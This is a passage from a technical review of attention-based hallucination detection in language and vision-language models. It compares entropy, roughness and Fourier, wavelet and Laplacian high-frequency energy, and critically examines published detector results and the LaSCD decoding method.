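Expanding each squared difference gives p_(j+1)² + p_j² − 2 p_j p_(j+1). In the sum over the row, the square of every weight appears twice, except at the two ends, where it appears once. Therefore

R = 2 Σ p_j² − 2 Σ p_j p_(j+1) − (p_1² + p_N²)

The first term equals 2M² divided by the effective support, so it depends on mass and concentration but not on order. Only the end terms and the products of neighbouring weights depend on order.

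| Row | 2 × sum of squares | 2 × neighbour products | End terms | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In a long document, the end terms are usually negligible unless the first token is an attention sink. A sink with a weight of 0.5 followed by a token with almost none adds about 0.25 to the roughness, which is more than the total roughness of row B.

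Since weights are never negative, the first term is a ceiling on roughness, and the order of the weights determines how far below it a row falls. Depending on their order, the eight weights above give a roughness between 0.02 and 0.19. But the ceiling depends on the row's mass and concentration. Halving every weight in row B would leave its entropy at 1.33 nats but lower its roughness to 0.04, the same as row A's. A difference in roughness between two real rows is therefore clear evidence about order only if their mass and effective support match.

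Qi and colleagues give two examples from real heads. In one head, a hallucinated token and a supported token have the same lookback ratio, and in another, two such tokens have the same context entropy. In both pairs, the tokens differ substantially in high-frequency energy, the energy left after filtering out slow variation in attention along the context. High-frequency energy therefore isn't determined by either the lookback ratio or the entropy alone. But the examples don't show that the order of the attention weights makes the difference, because two rows with equal lookback ratios can differ in concentration, and two rows with equal entropy can differ in mass.

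### "Diffuse" and "jagged" are different claims

Two more rows with a mass of 0.6 show how far entropy and roughness can diverge. One puts all of it on a single token in the middle of the caption, while the other spreads it evenly, with 0.075 on each token.

| Row | Entropy (nats) | Effective support | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike | 0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| A | 1.33 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.33 | 3.6 | 0.16 |
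| Flat | 2.08 | 8.0 | 0 |

The flat row is the most suspicious and the spike the least if hallucinated attention is diffuse, but this order reverses if hallucinated attention is jagged. The two claims can agree in particular cases. For example, a row with 0.12 on each of tokens 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 has an entropy of 1.61 and a roughness of 0.07, so it is both more diffuse and more jagged than row A. But at a fixed mass, spreading attention over more tokens lowers the maximum possible roughness. Jalilifard and colleagues found more diffuse attention in hallucinated answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so one would expect less roughness in those answers unless the arrangement or the mass also changed.

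The conflict appears even in a theoretical argument for the jagged view. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It treats hallucinated attention as ordinary attention plus random noise that averages to zero, and proves that the noise raises the expected squared high-frequency energy. The same noise lowers entropy on average, because entropy is concave, so hallucinated attention in this model is more jagged but less diffuse. For example, if two tokens each receive 0.5 of the attention, moving 0.1 from either token to the other reduces entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats.

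Sometimes "diffuse" is itself partly a claim about arrangement. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, found that attention is compact when a model names an object that is in the image, and scattered when it names one that is not. Their score works in four steps:

1. Average the heads of a layer and keep the tenth of the image patches with the most attention.
2. Join adjacent patches into regions and discard the small regions.
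3. Compute the normalised entropy of attention over the remaining background.
4. Multiply this entropy by one minus the attention in the regions that survived step 2.

A text version that kept four tokens and required at least two of them to be adjacent would find a region with a mass of 0.6 in row A and none in row B. Using only this score from each layer, a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77 on three models. The score combines mass, entropy and adjacency, so this result doesn't show how much adjacency contributes.

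*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures entropy over the objects in an image instead of single patches, which preserves a different part of the arrangement. For the caption, the equivalent units would be phrases. With "Museum of Art", "in Oslo" and "by Berg." as the units, the entropy is 0.87 nats for row A and 1.01 for row B. The measure still ignores the order of the phrases and of the tokens inside them.

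### Order across the response and across layers

The order of the context tokens is one of three orders that a detector can discard. Matys and colleagues describe the attention record of a response as having four dimensions: layers, heads, response tokens and context tokens. The table shows how successive reductions change this record for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It uses the average lengths that Qi and colleagues report for RAGTruth summaries, which are 840 prompt tokens and 153 response tokens.

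| Reduction | Numbers left | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131.6 million | – |
| Sum or entropy over the context | 156,672 | Which context tokens had the weight, and their order |
| Average over the response | 1,024 | Which response token each value came from, and the order of the steps |
| Average over the heads of each layer | 32 | Differences between heads |
| Average over layers | 1 | The depth at which attention changed |

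Averaging over the response also dilutes the signal. On average, about eight of the 153 tokens in these summaries are hallucinated. If a head's entropy rises by 0.10 on those eight tokens, its average rises by only 0.005. Van Dijk averages over the whole answer. Matys and colleagues average over windows of eight tokens, so a single hallucinated token still makes up an eighth of the average. Volodichev and colleagues add the minimum and maximum, which can preserve one unusual token's value but not its position.

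Roughness does not recover the order of the steps. For example, Waldendorf and colleagues found that a diagonal attention pattern in speech models breaks down during hallucinations. If each row is a narrow peak of the same shape, every row has the same mass and entropy whether or not the diagonal is intact, and the same roughness apart from effects at the ends of the rows. Detecting the breakdown requires comparing positions between rows.

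There is little evidence so far that the order of the steps helps detect hallucinations in answers based on a text. Matys and colleagues tried LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence in order, but dropped them early because they performed poorly. They give no figures, and the failure may have had other causes, such as too little training data.

The third kind of order lost is the order of the layers. More and Pawar's dispersion score is the standard deviation of the layer averages, so it is the same for layer entropies of 1, 3, 1, 3 and of 1, 1, 3, 3. A plain average discards even more. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025), entropy over the image was generally lower for real objects than for hallucinated ones, but the difference reversed in certain layers, so averaging over layers cancels part of it.

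A case from Cao and colleagues shows what following the layers in sequence can add. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. Attention mass on the image was highest in the layer where confidence in the wrong answer peaked. High-frequency energy peaked in an earlier layer, as "yes" began to rise steadily, and was lowest in a deeper layer where "no" briefly overtook "yes".

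On a set of questions the model got wrong, the layer with the lowest energy favoured the right answer in 43 percent of cases, compared with 7.7 percent for the layer with the most mass. But the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a layer whose favoured answer was unrelated to the model's final answer could be right about half the time.

Cao and colleagues also used these layers to correct the model's output. Choosing layers by energy lowered the score on a measure of invented objects in image descriptions from 32.7 to 26.2, compared with 28.8 for entropy and 30.4 for mass. Energy did best, but it also depends on mass and concentration, so the gain need not come from how attention is arranged. A version that treated the image as a single line of patches, ignoring which patches lie above one another, did almost as well at 26.4.

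Attention rollout, one of the methods that Hajji and colleagues describe, depends on the order of the layers. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices to estimate how information travels through the whole model. Suppose token 2 reads token 1 in the first layer and token 3 reads token 2 in the second. Token 3 then receives information from token 1. If the layers are swapped, token 3 reads token 2 before token 2 has read token 1, so it receives nothing from token 1.

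### What one number per head keeps

Averaging the heads' weights before computing a statistic can give a very different result from computing it on each head. Suppose one head puts 0.15 on each odd-numbered token of the caption and another puts 0.15 on each even-numbered token. Each head has an entropy of 1.39 nats and a roughness of 0.16. Their average is the flat row, with an entropy of 2.08 nats and a roughness of zero. Nguyen and colleagues average the heads first, so a high score may come from focused heads that attend to different tokens. Aiersilan computes each head's entropy before averaging, which avoids this problem but not the cancellation between heads described earlier.

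A vector with one entropy per head avoids both problems. Some heads also specialise, so their mass may indirectly indicate what kind of token they attend to. But the vector still doesn't capture the order of weights within each row. Shuffling the context weights of all 1,024 heads, each in a different way, would leave every entropy unchanged.

Qi and colleagues' detector keeps only one number per head for the context and one for the response, as their entropy baseline does. Their objection therefore cannot be to using single numbers, and any advantage must come from which number they compute.

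One number per head also does not show whether two heads attend to the same tokens. Two heads that both have row A give the same two entropies as one head with row A and another with row B. The cosine similarity that Matys and colleagues compute between heads is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Shuffling both rows in the same way would not change this similarity, so it measures agreement between heads without using the order of the text.

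## Treating attention over the context as a signal with frequencies

Qi and colleagues built their detector on high-frequency energy, which measures the fastest variation in a head's attention along the text. They chose it because mass, entropy and transition statistics do not capture how attention varies from one context token to the next.

### The algorithm

For each response token, the detector works as follows:

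1. Take each head's weights on the context tokens, in text order, as one signal, and its weights on the earlier response tokens as another.
2. Pass each signal through a high-pass filter, which removes slow variation and keeps fast variation.
3. Compute the norm of what remains (the square root of the sum of squares). This is the high-frequency energy.
4. Join the energies of all heads in all layers into one list.
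5. Feed the list to a logistic regression, which estimates whether the token is hallucinated.

The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning with the same abstract as the February preprint. In a plain-language summary for the conference, Qi and colleagues compare attention to a reader's eyes darting between sentences, and suggest that how steady a model's attention is indicates how trustworthy the model is. The comparison can mislead because eyes dart over time, while the detector never compares one step with the next. High energy means that attention is uneven across the text at a single step.

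### Three filters

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, each with a frequency in cycles per token. Attention that rises and falls once over a whole paragraph consists mainly of low-frequency waves. The fastest possible wave switches between high and low at every token. It completes a cycle in two tokens, so its frequency is 0.5, called the Nyquist limit.

Qi and colleagues remove every wave with a frequency below 0.45 and turn the rest back into a signal over tokens. A frequency of 0.45 already means one cycle every 2.2 tokens, so only about a tenth of the coefficients remain for a prompt of 840 tokens, the average for RAGTruth summaries. They tried many cutoffs and found that performance was stable over a broad range but fell once the cutoff rose above 0.45.

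The wavelet transform splits a signal into a coarse version about half as long and a list of the details needed to restore the original. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, takes neighbouring values in pairs. The coarse version holds the sum of each pair and the details hold the difference, both divided by √2. Qi and colleagues use a Daubechies-4 wavelet, which in the usual software combines eight neighbouring weights instead of two. Its details are zero wherever the weights follow a straight line or a gentle curve. Qi and colleagues split the signal once and keep only the details, which roughly keeps the waves with a cycle shorter than four tokens.

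The discrete Laplacian compares each weight with its two neighbours:

L_j = p_(j−1) − 2p_j + p_(j+1)

The Laplacian has no settings to tune. It is zero where attention is level or changes at a constant rate, and large at a spike. It multiplies a wave of frequency f by 2 − 2 cos(2πf), which grows from 0 for the slowest waves to 4 for the fastest.

The caption "Museum of Art in Oslo by Berg." shows how the filters differ. The table gives the energy of three attention rows from the earlier examples, each with a context mass of 0.6. Row A concentrates on one phrase, row B gives its weight to "Museum", "Art", "Oslo" and "Berg", and the spike puts all its context weight on one token in the middle. The example uses the Haar wavelet instead of Daubechies-4 because Haar is easy to check by hand.

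| Row | Fourier, cutoff 0.45 | Haar wavelet | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Single spike | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.47 |

With eight tokens, only the alternating wave passes the Fourier cutoff. Its coefficient is the total weight on odd-numbered tokens minus the total on even-numbered tokens, divided by √8. This is (0.3 − 0.3)/√8 = 0 for row A and 0.6/√8 ≈ 0.21 for row B.

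All three filters rank the phrase below the scattered tokens, as Qi and colleagues intend. But a single spike scores at least as high as row B, because it contains waves of every frequency at equal strength. In a long context, a lone token with weight p has a Fourier energy of about 0.32p and a Laplacian energy of about 2.45p. The band that the Fourier filter keeps contributes only about a quarter of the spike's squared Laplacian energy, so the two filters measure fairly different things.

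### Results for tokens and windows

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each of the three RAGTruth tasks, they trained on 793 to 883 responses and tested on 150. For HalluRAG, they trained on 756 and tested on 162. The table gives AUROC for single tokens and for eight-token windows, averaged over the four test sets.

| Detector | Llama 7B, tokens | Llama 13B, tokens | Mistral 7B, tokens | Llama 7B, windows | Llama 13B, windows | Mistral 7B, windows |
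|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.788 | 0.826 | 0.867 |
| Entropy | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Laplacian | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.849 | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| Wavelet | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.860 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| Fourier | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.883 |

(The wavelet scores for windows come from the paper's comparison of wavelet settings. In its full table of window results, the RAGTruth wavelet scores for Llama 13B and Mistral are identical to the token-level ones, which looks like a copying error.)

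On single tokens, the Fourier detector beats Lookback Lens in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but the median gain is only about 0.009. On summaries by Llama 13B, the score rises from 0.670 to 0.736, which accounts for more than a third of the total gain. On Mistral's answers to questions, Lookback Lens scores slightly higher, at 0.915 against 0.910.

The gains are larger for windows and again largest for summaries, where the Fourier detector raises AUROC from 0.664 to 0.764 for Llama 7B and from 0.708 to 0.790 for Llama 13B, but only from 0.808 to 0.819 for Mistral.

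It is hard to say how much confidence these differences deserve. The 150 test summaries contain about 23,000 tokens, roughly 1,200 of them hallucinated, but tokens from the same response are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would. Qi and colleagues give no error bars. The scores in their comparison of wavelet settings match those in the main results, so they seem to have chosen the settings on the test sets. That choice matters little, though, since changing the treatment of the signal's ends changes the token-level averages by less than 0.01.

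The Laplacian result fits the theory poorly, because the Laplacian measures jaggedness most directly of the three filters but does no better than Lookback Lens on average. Qi and colleagues suggest that attention is sparse and uneven, and that this favours a filter that gathers fast variation from the whole sequence, but the Laplacian score also sums over the whole sequence. The filters differ mainly in which frequencies they keep and how strongly they weight them, so the Fourier detector's lead may come from something more specific than jagged attention.

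A baseline that uses the variance of the attention weights, a simpler measure of concentration, averaged only 0.603 to 0.690 on single tokens. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because variance takes tiny values in a long context. A lone weight of 0.3 among 840 tokens gives a variance of about 0.0001 but a Fourier energy of about 0.1. The default penalty in logistic regression discourages the large coefficients that such small inputs need. Unless Qi and colleagues rescaled the inputs first, the baseline may have failed only because of this penalty.

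The other baselines need no labelled training tokens, and they scored lower. SelfCheckGPT, which compares a response with others sampled from the model, did best among them, with averages of 0.69 to 0.73.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Qi and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. The table gives token-level AUROC, apparently for Llama 7B, since the same-task scores match that model's.

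| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Data-to-text | 0.634 | 0.667 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| Data-to-text | Questions | 0.784 | 0.828 |
| Data-to-text | Summaries | 0.640 | 0.704 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| Summaries | Data-to-text | 0.721 | 0.723 |

Both detectors score much lower when the task changes. The Fourier detector's average falls from 0.820 when the tasks match to 0.737 on these six tests, while Lookback Lens falls from 0.803 to 0.702, so the Fourier detector's lead grows from about 2 points to 3.5. The cross-task results are better evidence for high-frequency energy as a sign of hallucination than the same-task scores, because a probe that had only learned patterns specific to one task would not transfer. The test is still mild, since the same model wrote all the responses and the same project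 labelled them.

Detectors trained on question answering transfer worst. Qi and colleagues think that attention is more constrained and local in this task, so the coefficients learned there are less general. Hallucinations are also easier to detect in answers to questions than in summaries, which contributes to the pattern. Even a Fourier detector trained on summaries scores higher on question answering (0.823) than on summaries (0.743).

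### Which heads and which tokens matter

In Llama 7B, the Fourier detector's coefficients are largest in magnitude around layer 14 of 32. Qi and colleagues connect this with earlier work that places factual and semantic processing in the middle layers. Coefficient size is only a rough guide to importance, because a head with small energies needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

Qi and colleagues also tested the detector using only the heads with the largest coefficients. With all 1,024 heads, the Fourier detector for Llama 7B had an average AUROC of 0.821 on RAGTruth. It scored 0.792 with the top 100 heads, 0.768 with the top 50 and 0.700 with the top 10. They describe the signal as sparse because 100 heads recover more than 95 percent of the original AUROC. That percentage overstates how much performance is kept, because a useless detector already has an AUROC of 0.5. The top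 100 heads keep 91 percent of the full detector's margin above 0.5 on RAGTruth and 85 percent on HalluRAG.

The most surprising result concerns attention to the response. The table gives token-level AUROC for Fourier detectors that each use only one of the two signals.

| Model | Test | Both signals | Context only | Response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | RAGTruth average | 0.821 | 0.814 | 0.794 |
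| Llama 7B | HalluRAG | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.735 |
| Llama 13B | RAGTruth average | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| Llama 13B | HalluRAG | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.764 |
| Mistral 7B | RAGTruth average | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.853 |
| Mistral 7B | HalluRAG | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.791 |

The context signal is the better of the two, as the theory predicts, and does almost as well alone as both do together. With the same number of inputs, it also beats Lookback Lens by about 1 to 2 points averaged over the four test sets.

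But a detector that ignores the supplied text loses only about 1 to 4 points, and on RAGTruth it comes within about a point of Lookback Lens. These detectors must therefore pick up something besides jagged attention over the passage. Position may contribute. The response signal grows by one token at each step, so its energy probably partly reflects how far the response has progressed, much as the lookback ratio does.

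### Equal ratios, equal entropies and different energies

The two pairs of tokens described earlier, one with equal lookback ratios and one with equal context entropies, come from head 9 of layer 13 and head 29 of layer 15. Their raw attention curves are much messier than the paper's schematic drawing, which contrasts smooth attention for a supported token with jagged attention for a hallucinated one. Qi and colleagues note that in the real heads, both kinds of token have sparse, uneven attention with sharp peaks. The difference in energy they rely on is one of degree, and they find it only after filtering.

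The experiments also don't settle whether hallucination raises the high-frequency energy in attention. Qi and colleagues conclude that it does, and the conference summary says attention oscillates rapidly when a model makes things up. But they give no average energies for hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens, and their analyses of heads and layers use the absolute values of the coefficients, which hide the sign. Energy may rise in some heads and fall in others, as the lookback ratio does.

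### The same idea applied to images

Cao and colleagues applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. These models split the image into a grid of patches and process each patch as a token. Smoothness has a clearer meaning for images than for text, because neighbouring patches often show the same object, while neighbouring words can be as different as a name and a preposition.

Their measure is a two-dimensional Laplacian. For every patch, it adds the weights of the four adjacent patches and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. A layer's energy is the norm of the results, averaged over its heads.

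Suppose a head gives four patches 0.1 each. The energy is 0.49 if they form a two-by-two block away from the edge of the image, and 0.89 if they are far apart. This is the contrast between coherent and fragmented attention that Cao and colleagues have in mind. But if the head puts the whole 0.4 on one patch, the energy rises to 1.79, even though this is the least fragmented arrangement possible.

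Cao and colleagues use the energy to choose layers, not to classify tokens. Their method, LaSCD, works in four steps each time the model generates a token:

1. Compute the energy of each layer from 8 to 29 and find the layer where it is highest.
2. Convert that layer's hidden state into scores for the next token, as the model normally does only after the last layer.
3. Combine these scores with the final ones using z = (1 + α) z_final − α z_peak, with α usually 0.1.
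4. On some benchmarks, add a fraction of the scores from the layer with the lowest energy.

Suppose the final scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.9 for "no", and the peak layer's scores are 3.0 and 1.0. The combined scores are 1.90 for "yes" and 1.99 for "no", so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The method penalises a token that already scored high at the peak layer. To avoid promoting nonsense, it considers only tokens that are plausible according to the final layer's scores.

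The reasoning rests on the earlier finding that, on questions the model got wrong, the layer with the least energy favoured the right answer far more often than the layer with the most attention on the image. Cao and colleagues also found that the hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher for the layer with the most energy than for the layer with low attention to the image.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) supports the claim that attention mass is not the problem. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, described 500 photographs, the objects it hallucinated received about as much attention on the image as the objects that were there. In both cases, attention focused on specific regions. This focus fits poorly with the idea that attention is fragmented during hallucination, and with the scattered attention that Nguyen and colleagues report for the same model.

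LaSCD did well at reducing hallucinations on still images. The table compares it with the unmodified model and the best competing method in each test.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | LaSCD | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Invented share of all objects mentioned (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 15.4% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
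| POPE, questions about whether an object is present | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| POPE | InstructBLIP | 76.3% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| HallusionBench, overall accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | 41.5% | 46.2% | 42.5% |

The descriptions stayed about as long as before and mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so LaSCD did not succeed by making the model say less.

The video results are less convincing. Cao and colleagues report that Video-LLaVA's overall score rose from 0.197 to 0.522, but that is higher than the model's score in any of the five categories, so it can't be their average. The plain average of the categories rose from 0.172 to 0.281, about level with the best competitor. For a second video model, the plain average fell slightly, from 0.324 to 0.311, although the reported overall score rose.

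It is also unclear how much of the improvement on images comes from the energy. In the comparison of layer choices described earlier, choosing layers by energy lowered the score for invented objects (the average of the first two measures in the table) from 32.7 to 26.2. Always using layer 20 lowered it to 29.0, so more than half of the gain needs no measure of attention. Choosing layers by entropy did barely better than always using layer 20, and choosing them by attention mass did worse, so energy still did clearly better than these alternatives.

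The Laplacian only makes sense if the order of the image tokens follows the spatial layout of the image. Some models pool or resample patches before the language model processes them, so adjacent tokens may come from distant parts of the image.

### Other frequency analyses and later work

In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) also apply frequency analysis to image attention, but their findings don't fit a simple link between jaggedness and hallucination. They describe two kinds of failure in LLaVA-1.5. In one, the model attends to the right region but misidentifies the object, for example mistaking a bench for a chair. In the other, which they call localized fixation, attention stays fixed on a dense, contiguous patch that has little to do with the current word.

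The second kind of attention is compact and wrong. If it were spread evenly over a block of patches, it would have little high-frequency energy, and a detector that uses jagged attention as a sign of hallucination would classify it as well grounded. The first kind may look the same as attention for a correct answer, so neither mass nor energy would be likely to reveal the error, which is the visual counterpart of the ultrasound error.

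Lu and colleagues also compared the frequency content of the queries and keys that produce the attention scores. In hallucinated cases, the queries from the text had less high-frequency energy than usual in the middle and late layers. They attribute this to vague queries failing to match the right patches, which lets sharp but irrelevant details capture the attention. This doesn't directly contradict Qi and colleagues, since low-frequency queries could still produce jagged attention weights, but it shows that hallucination can go with either more or less high-frequency energy, depending on which part of the computation one measures.

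In heads that contribute little to vision, strong attention sinks act as isolated spikes, whose energy spreads across all frequencies. Lu and colleagues use this property to tell heads apart, preferring those whose energy is concentrated in low frequencies. Sinks have the same effect in text, where a start token with a weight of 0.5 gives a Fourier energy of about 0.16 by itself. If its weight drops to 0.4, the energy drops to about 0.13, even if the rest of the head's attention is perfectly smooth. Qi and colleagues describe no step that removes sinks in their text detector, so some of its features may mainly measure the sink's strength.

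No one seems to have independently replicated the text detector yet. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, October 2026) introduces DarkLens, another detector of unsupported text from the team that developed INTRYGUE. DarkLens estimates reliance on the context from the share of a hidden state that lies in directions with almost no effect on the output probabilities, so it needs no attention weights. The paper's main comparison covers ReDeEP, RAUQ, LLM-Check and several other methods, but not the frequency detector or Lookback Lens, both of which need labelled data to train a probe.

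The same study by Kuleshova and colleagues used six open models, but RAGTruth has labels for only three of them: Mistral-7B and the two Llama 2 models. Qi and colleagues tested the same three. Newer models are harder to test because applying the frequency detector to their own answers would require new token-level labels.

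## Whether token order explains the gain from high-frequency features

The frequency detector beats Lookback Lens and the entropy baseline on most tests, usually by small margins. This gain may come from token order, since high-frequency energy depends on the order of the context weights, while attention mass and entropy do not. It could also come from some of the other differences between energy and those baselines.

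### Comparing frequency bands

The best evidence for order comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues changed only the filter. They trained one version of the Fourier detector on high-frequency energy, one on low-frequency energy and one on the energy of the whole signal. The whole signal is a useful control because of Parseval's theorem, which states that squared values and squared wave sizes add up to the same total energy, apart from a constant. Without a filter, the energy of a head's context weights is therefore just

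√(Σ p_j²) = M / √(effective support)

This does not depend on token order. The unfiltered version has as many inputs as the high-frequency version and the same mixture of mass and concentration.

The high-frequency version had the highest average AUROC for all three models, on both single tokens and eight-token windows. Qi and colleagues chart the averages but give no figures for the other two versions. The chart's scale starts at about 0.78, and the high-frequency version scored 0.805 on tokens for Llama 7B, so its lead there is probably no more than about 0.025.

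The unfiltered and low-frequency versions did about equally well. Qi and colleagues infer that slow variation is much the same in supported and hallucinated text. But if the low-frequency version uses the same cutoff of 0.45, it keeps about nine tenths of the waves, including those that repeat every three tokens. It would then be nearly the same as the unfiltered signal, so its similar score is weak evidence about slow variation.

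### Separating order from mass and concentration

The paper defines the context signal as the raw attention weights and does not mention rescaling them to sum to one. Halving a head's context mass therefore halves its energy. Energy also rises as attention becomes more concentrated, and when the attention forms isolated spikes far apart, energy measures little besides mass and concentration.

To isolate the effect of order, one can ask how much energy the same weights would have in a random order. Averaged over all possible orders, the squared high-frequency energy is

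m/(N − 1) × (Σ p_j² − M²/N)

where m is the number of Fourier coefficients that the filter keeps, out of N. The bracket is N times the variance of the weights. Dividing the actual squared energy by this average gives a ratio that depends on arrangement but does not change if every weight doubles. The table applies it to the eight-token caption used earlier.

| Row | Squared energy | Average over all orders | Ratio |
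|---|---|---|---|
| A, one phrase | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| B, scattered words | 0.045 | 0.008 | 5.7 |
| B with every weight halved | 0.011 | 0.002 | 5.7 |
| Single spike | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |

Row B and the spike have the same energy, but most of Row B's energy comes from arrangement, while all of the spike's comes from concentration. A detector that used the ratio would test the claim about order much more directly than one that uses raw energy.

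High-frequency energy could outperform the baselines without any help from token order, because it reflects both attention mass and concentration. Lookback Lens measures how attention divides between context and response but not how concentrated it is. The entropy baseline measures concentration, but its formula uses normalised weights, so it probably doesn't capture the mass. The best evidence against this explanation is that unfiltered energy also reflects both but performs worse than high-frequency energy. In a long document, M²/N, where M is the attention mass and N is the number of tokens, is negligible (below 0.001 for a mass of 0.8 on 840 tokens). Unfiltered energy is therefore nearly proportional to the average high-frequency energy over random token orders, so comparing high-frequency with unfiltered energy comes close to comparing real attention with shuffled attention.

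Lookback Lens also gets only half as many inputs as the frequency detector. This matters less, because the context-only Fourier detector usually beats Lookback Lens with the same number of inputs. However, the Fourier detector leads by only 0.002 for Mistral on RAGTruth and trails by 0.011 for Llama 13B on HalluRAG. The entropy baseline has as many inputs as the frequency detector and still does worse.

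### The size of the inputs

The Fourier filter also weakens the band comparison by shrinking the inputs, and Qi and colleagues mention no rescaling. A lone weight keeps only about a third of its energy after filtering. To have the same effect, the smaller input needs a coefficient about three times as large, which increases the penalty in the logistic regression about tenfold.

A stronger penalty can reduce performance. This may be why the variance baseline scored much lower than unfiltered energy, although the two contain almost the same information.

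A moderately stronger penalty can also help by reducing overfitting, and the results show signs of overfitting. Removing the response half of the inputs to the Laplacian detector for Llama 13B raised its AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.802 to 0.814, a gain as large as many of the differences in dispute. The ranking of the three filters also fits this explanation. The Fourier filter shrinks a lone weight the most, the wavelet shrinks it less and the Laplacian enlarges it, and for both Llama models the filters with smaller outputs do better. The exception is Mistral on single tokens, where the wavelet beats the Fourier filter.

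None of this shows that the scale of the inputs causes the gain. An easy way to find out would be to give every input the same variance and tune the penalty on validation data.

### What the 0.45 cutoff measures

If order does matter, it may not matter in the way the coherence assumption suggests. Suppose a head gives equal weight p to two tokens in a long context and zero weight to the others. The table shows the energy in multiples of p.

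| Distance between the two tokens | Fourier, cutoff 0.45 | Fourier, cutoff 0.25 | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 3.46 |

The Laplacian gives a low value to attention on neighbouring tokens and a high value to attention on separated ones, as a measure of fragmentation should. With a cutoff of 0.45, the Fourier filter mostly responds to whether the distance between the tokens is odd or even. It's hard to see why attention to two tokens should count as fragmented when they are two or four positions apart but not three.

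Such a rhythm could come from tokenisation, which splits many names into two or more tokens, or from structured data, where short values often alternate with punctuation. Structured data is unlikely to explain much of the gain over Lookback Lens, since that gain was largest on news summaries rather than data-to-text writing. Adding up the attention weights within each word before filtering would test whether the splitting of names explains it.

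Qi and colleagues reply well that AUROC stays stable over a broad range of lower cutoffs. A wider band largely removes the odd-even effect (third column), and adding a second, slower level of wavelet details changed the token-level averages by less than 0.007. The detector therefore doesn't seem to depend on the two-token alternation. But lowering the cutoff also brings the feature closer to unfiltered energy, which doesn't depend on token order at all. AUROC should therefore also stay stable if most of the performance came from mass and concentration.

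The Laplacian results are harder to reconcile with the coherence assumption. The Laplacian detector scores slightly below Lookback Lens on average for both Llama models, and it transfers worse to new tasks than either Lookback Lens or the Fourier detector. In the six tests that train on one RAGTruth task and score windows from another, AUROC averages 0.754 for the Fourier detector, 0.734 for the wavelet, 0.713 for Lookback Lens and 0.682 for the Laplacian. If jagged attention were a general sign of hallucination, the Laplacian should transfer well too.

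The plateau suggests that the middle frequencies do little harm to the Fourier detector's performance. This weakens the objection that the Laplacian lets through too much of them, even though it still gives a wave that repeats every four tokens half the maximum amplification.

### A theorem about topics

Qi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect jagged attention. Their toy model has a single attention layer and a context whose tokens each belong to one of K topics. Each token's topic is random and independent of its neighbours' topics, and its representation is the topic's average plus noise. The proof has three steps:

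1. **Topic switches.** Two adjacent tokens have different topics with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two topics and 0.9 for ten.
2. **Jumps in scores.** If the average scores of any two topics differ by at least Δ, the expected squared difference between adjacent scores is at least (1 − 1/K)Δ², plus a term for the noise.
3. **Jumps in weights.** If two neighbours have scores that differ by d and weights that add up to w, softmax makes their weights differ by w × tanh(d/2). With w = 0.2 and d = 2, the difference is 0.15. An extra assumption ensures that enough of the score jumps fall on pairs with substantial weight.

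For a context with n adjacent pairs, it follows that

expected roughness ≥ C × n × (1 − 1/K) × Δ²

where C does not depend on K. More topics therefore raise the guaranteed minimum of roughness, though not necessarily the roughness itself.

This result does not involve hallucination. K, the number of topics, is a property of the context, so it cannot explain a difference between "rainy" and "December", which the model wrote from the same passage. Δ can differ between the two tokens because their queries differ. But a large Δ means that the head distinguishes sharply between topics, which sounds more like good grounding than bad.

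Assuming that neighbouring topics are independent is also unrealistic, because real text stays on one topic for a while. If each topic lasts 50 tokens, about 2 percent of adjacent token pairs switch topic, whether the passage has two topics or twenty.

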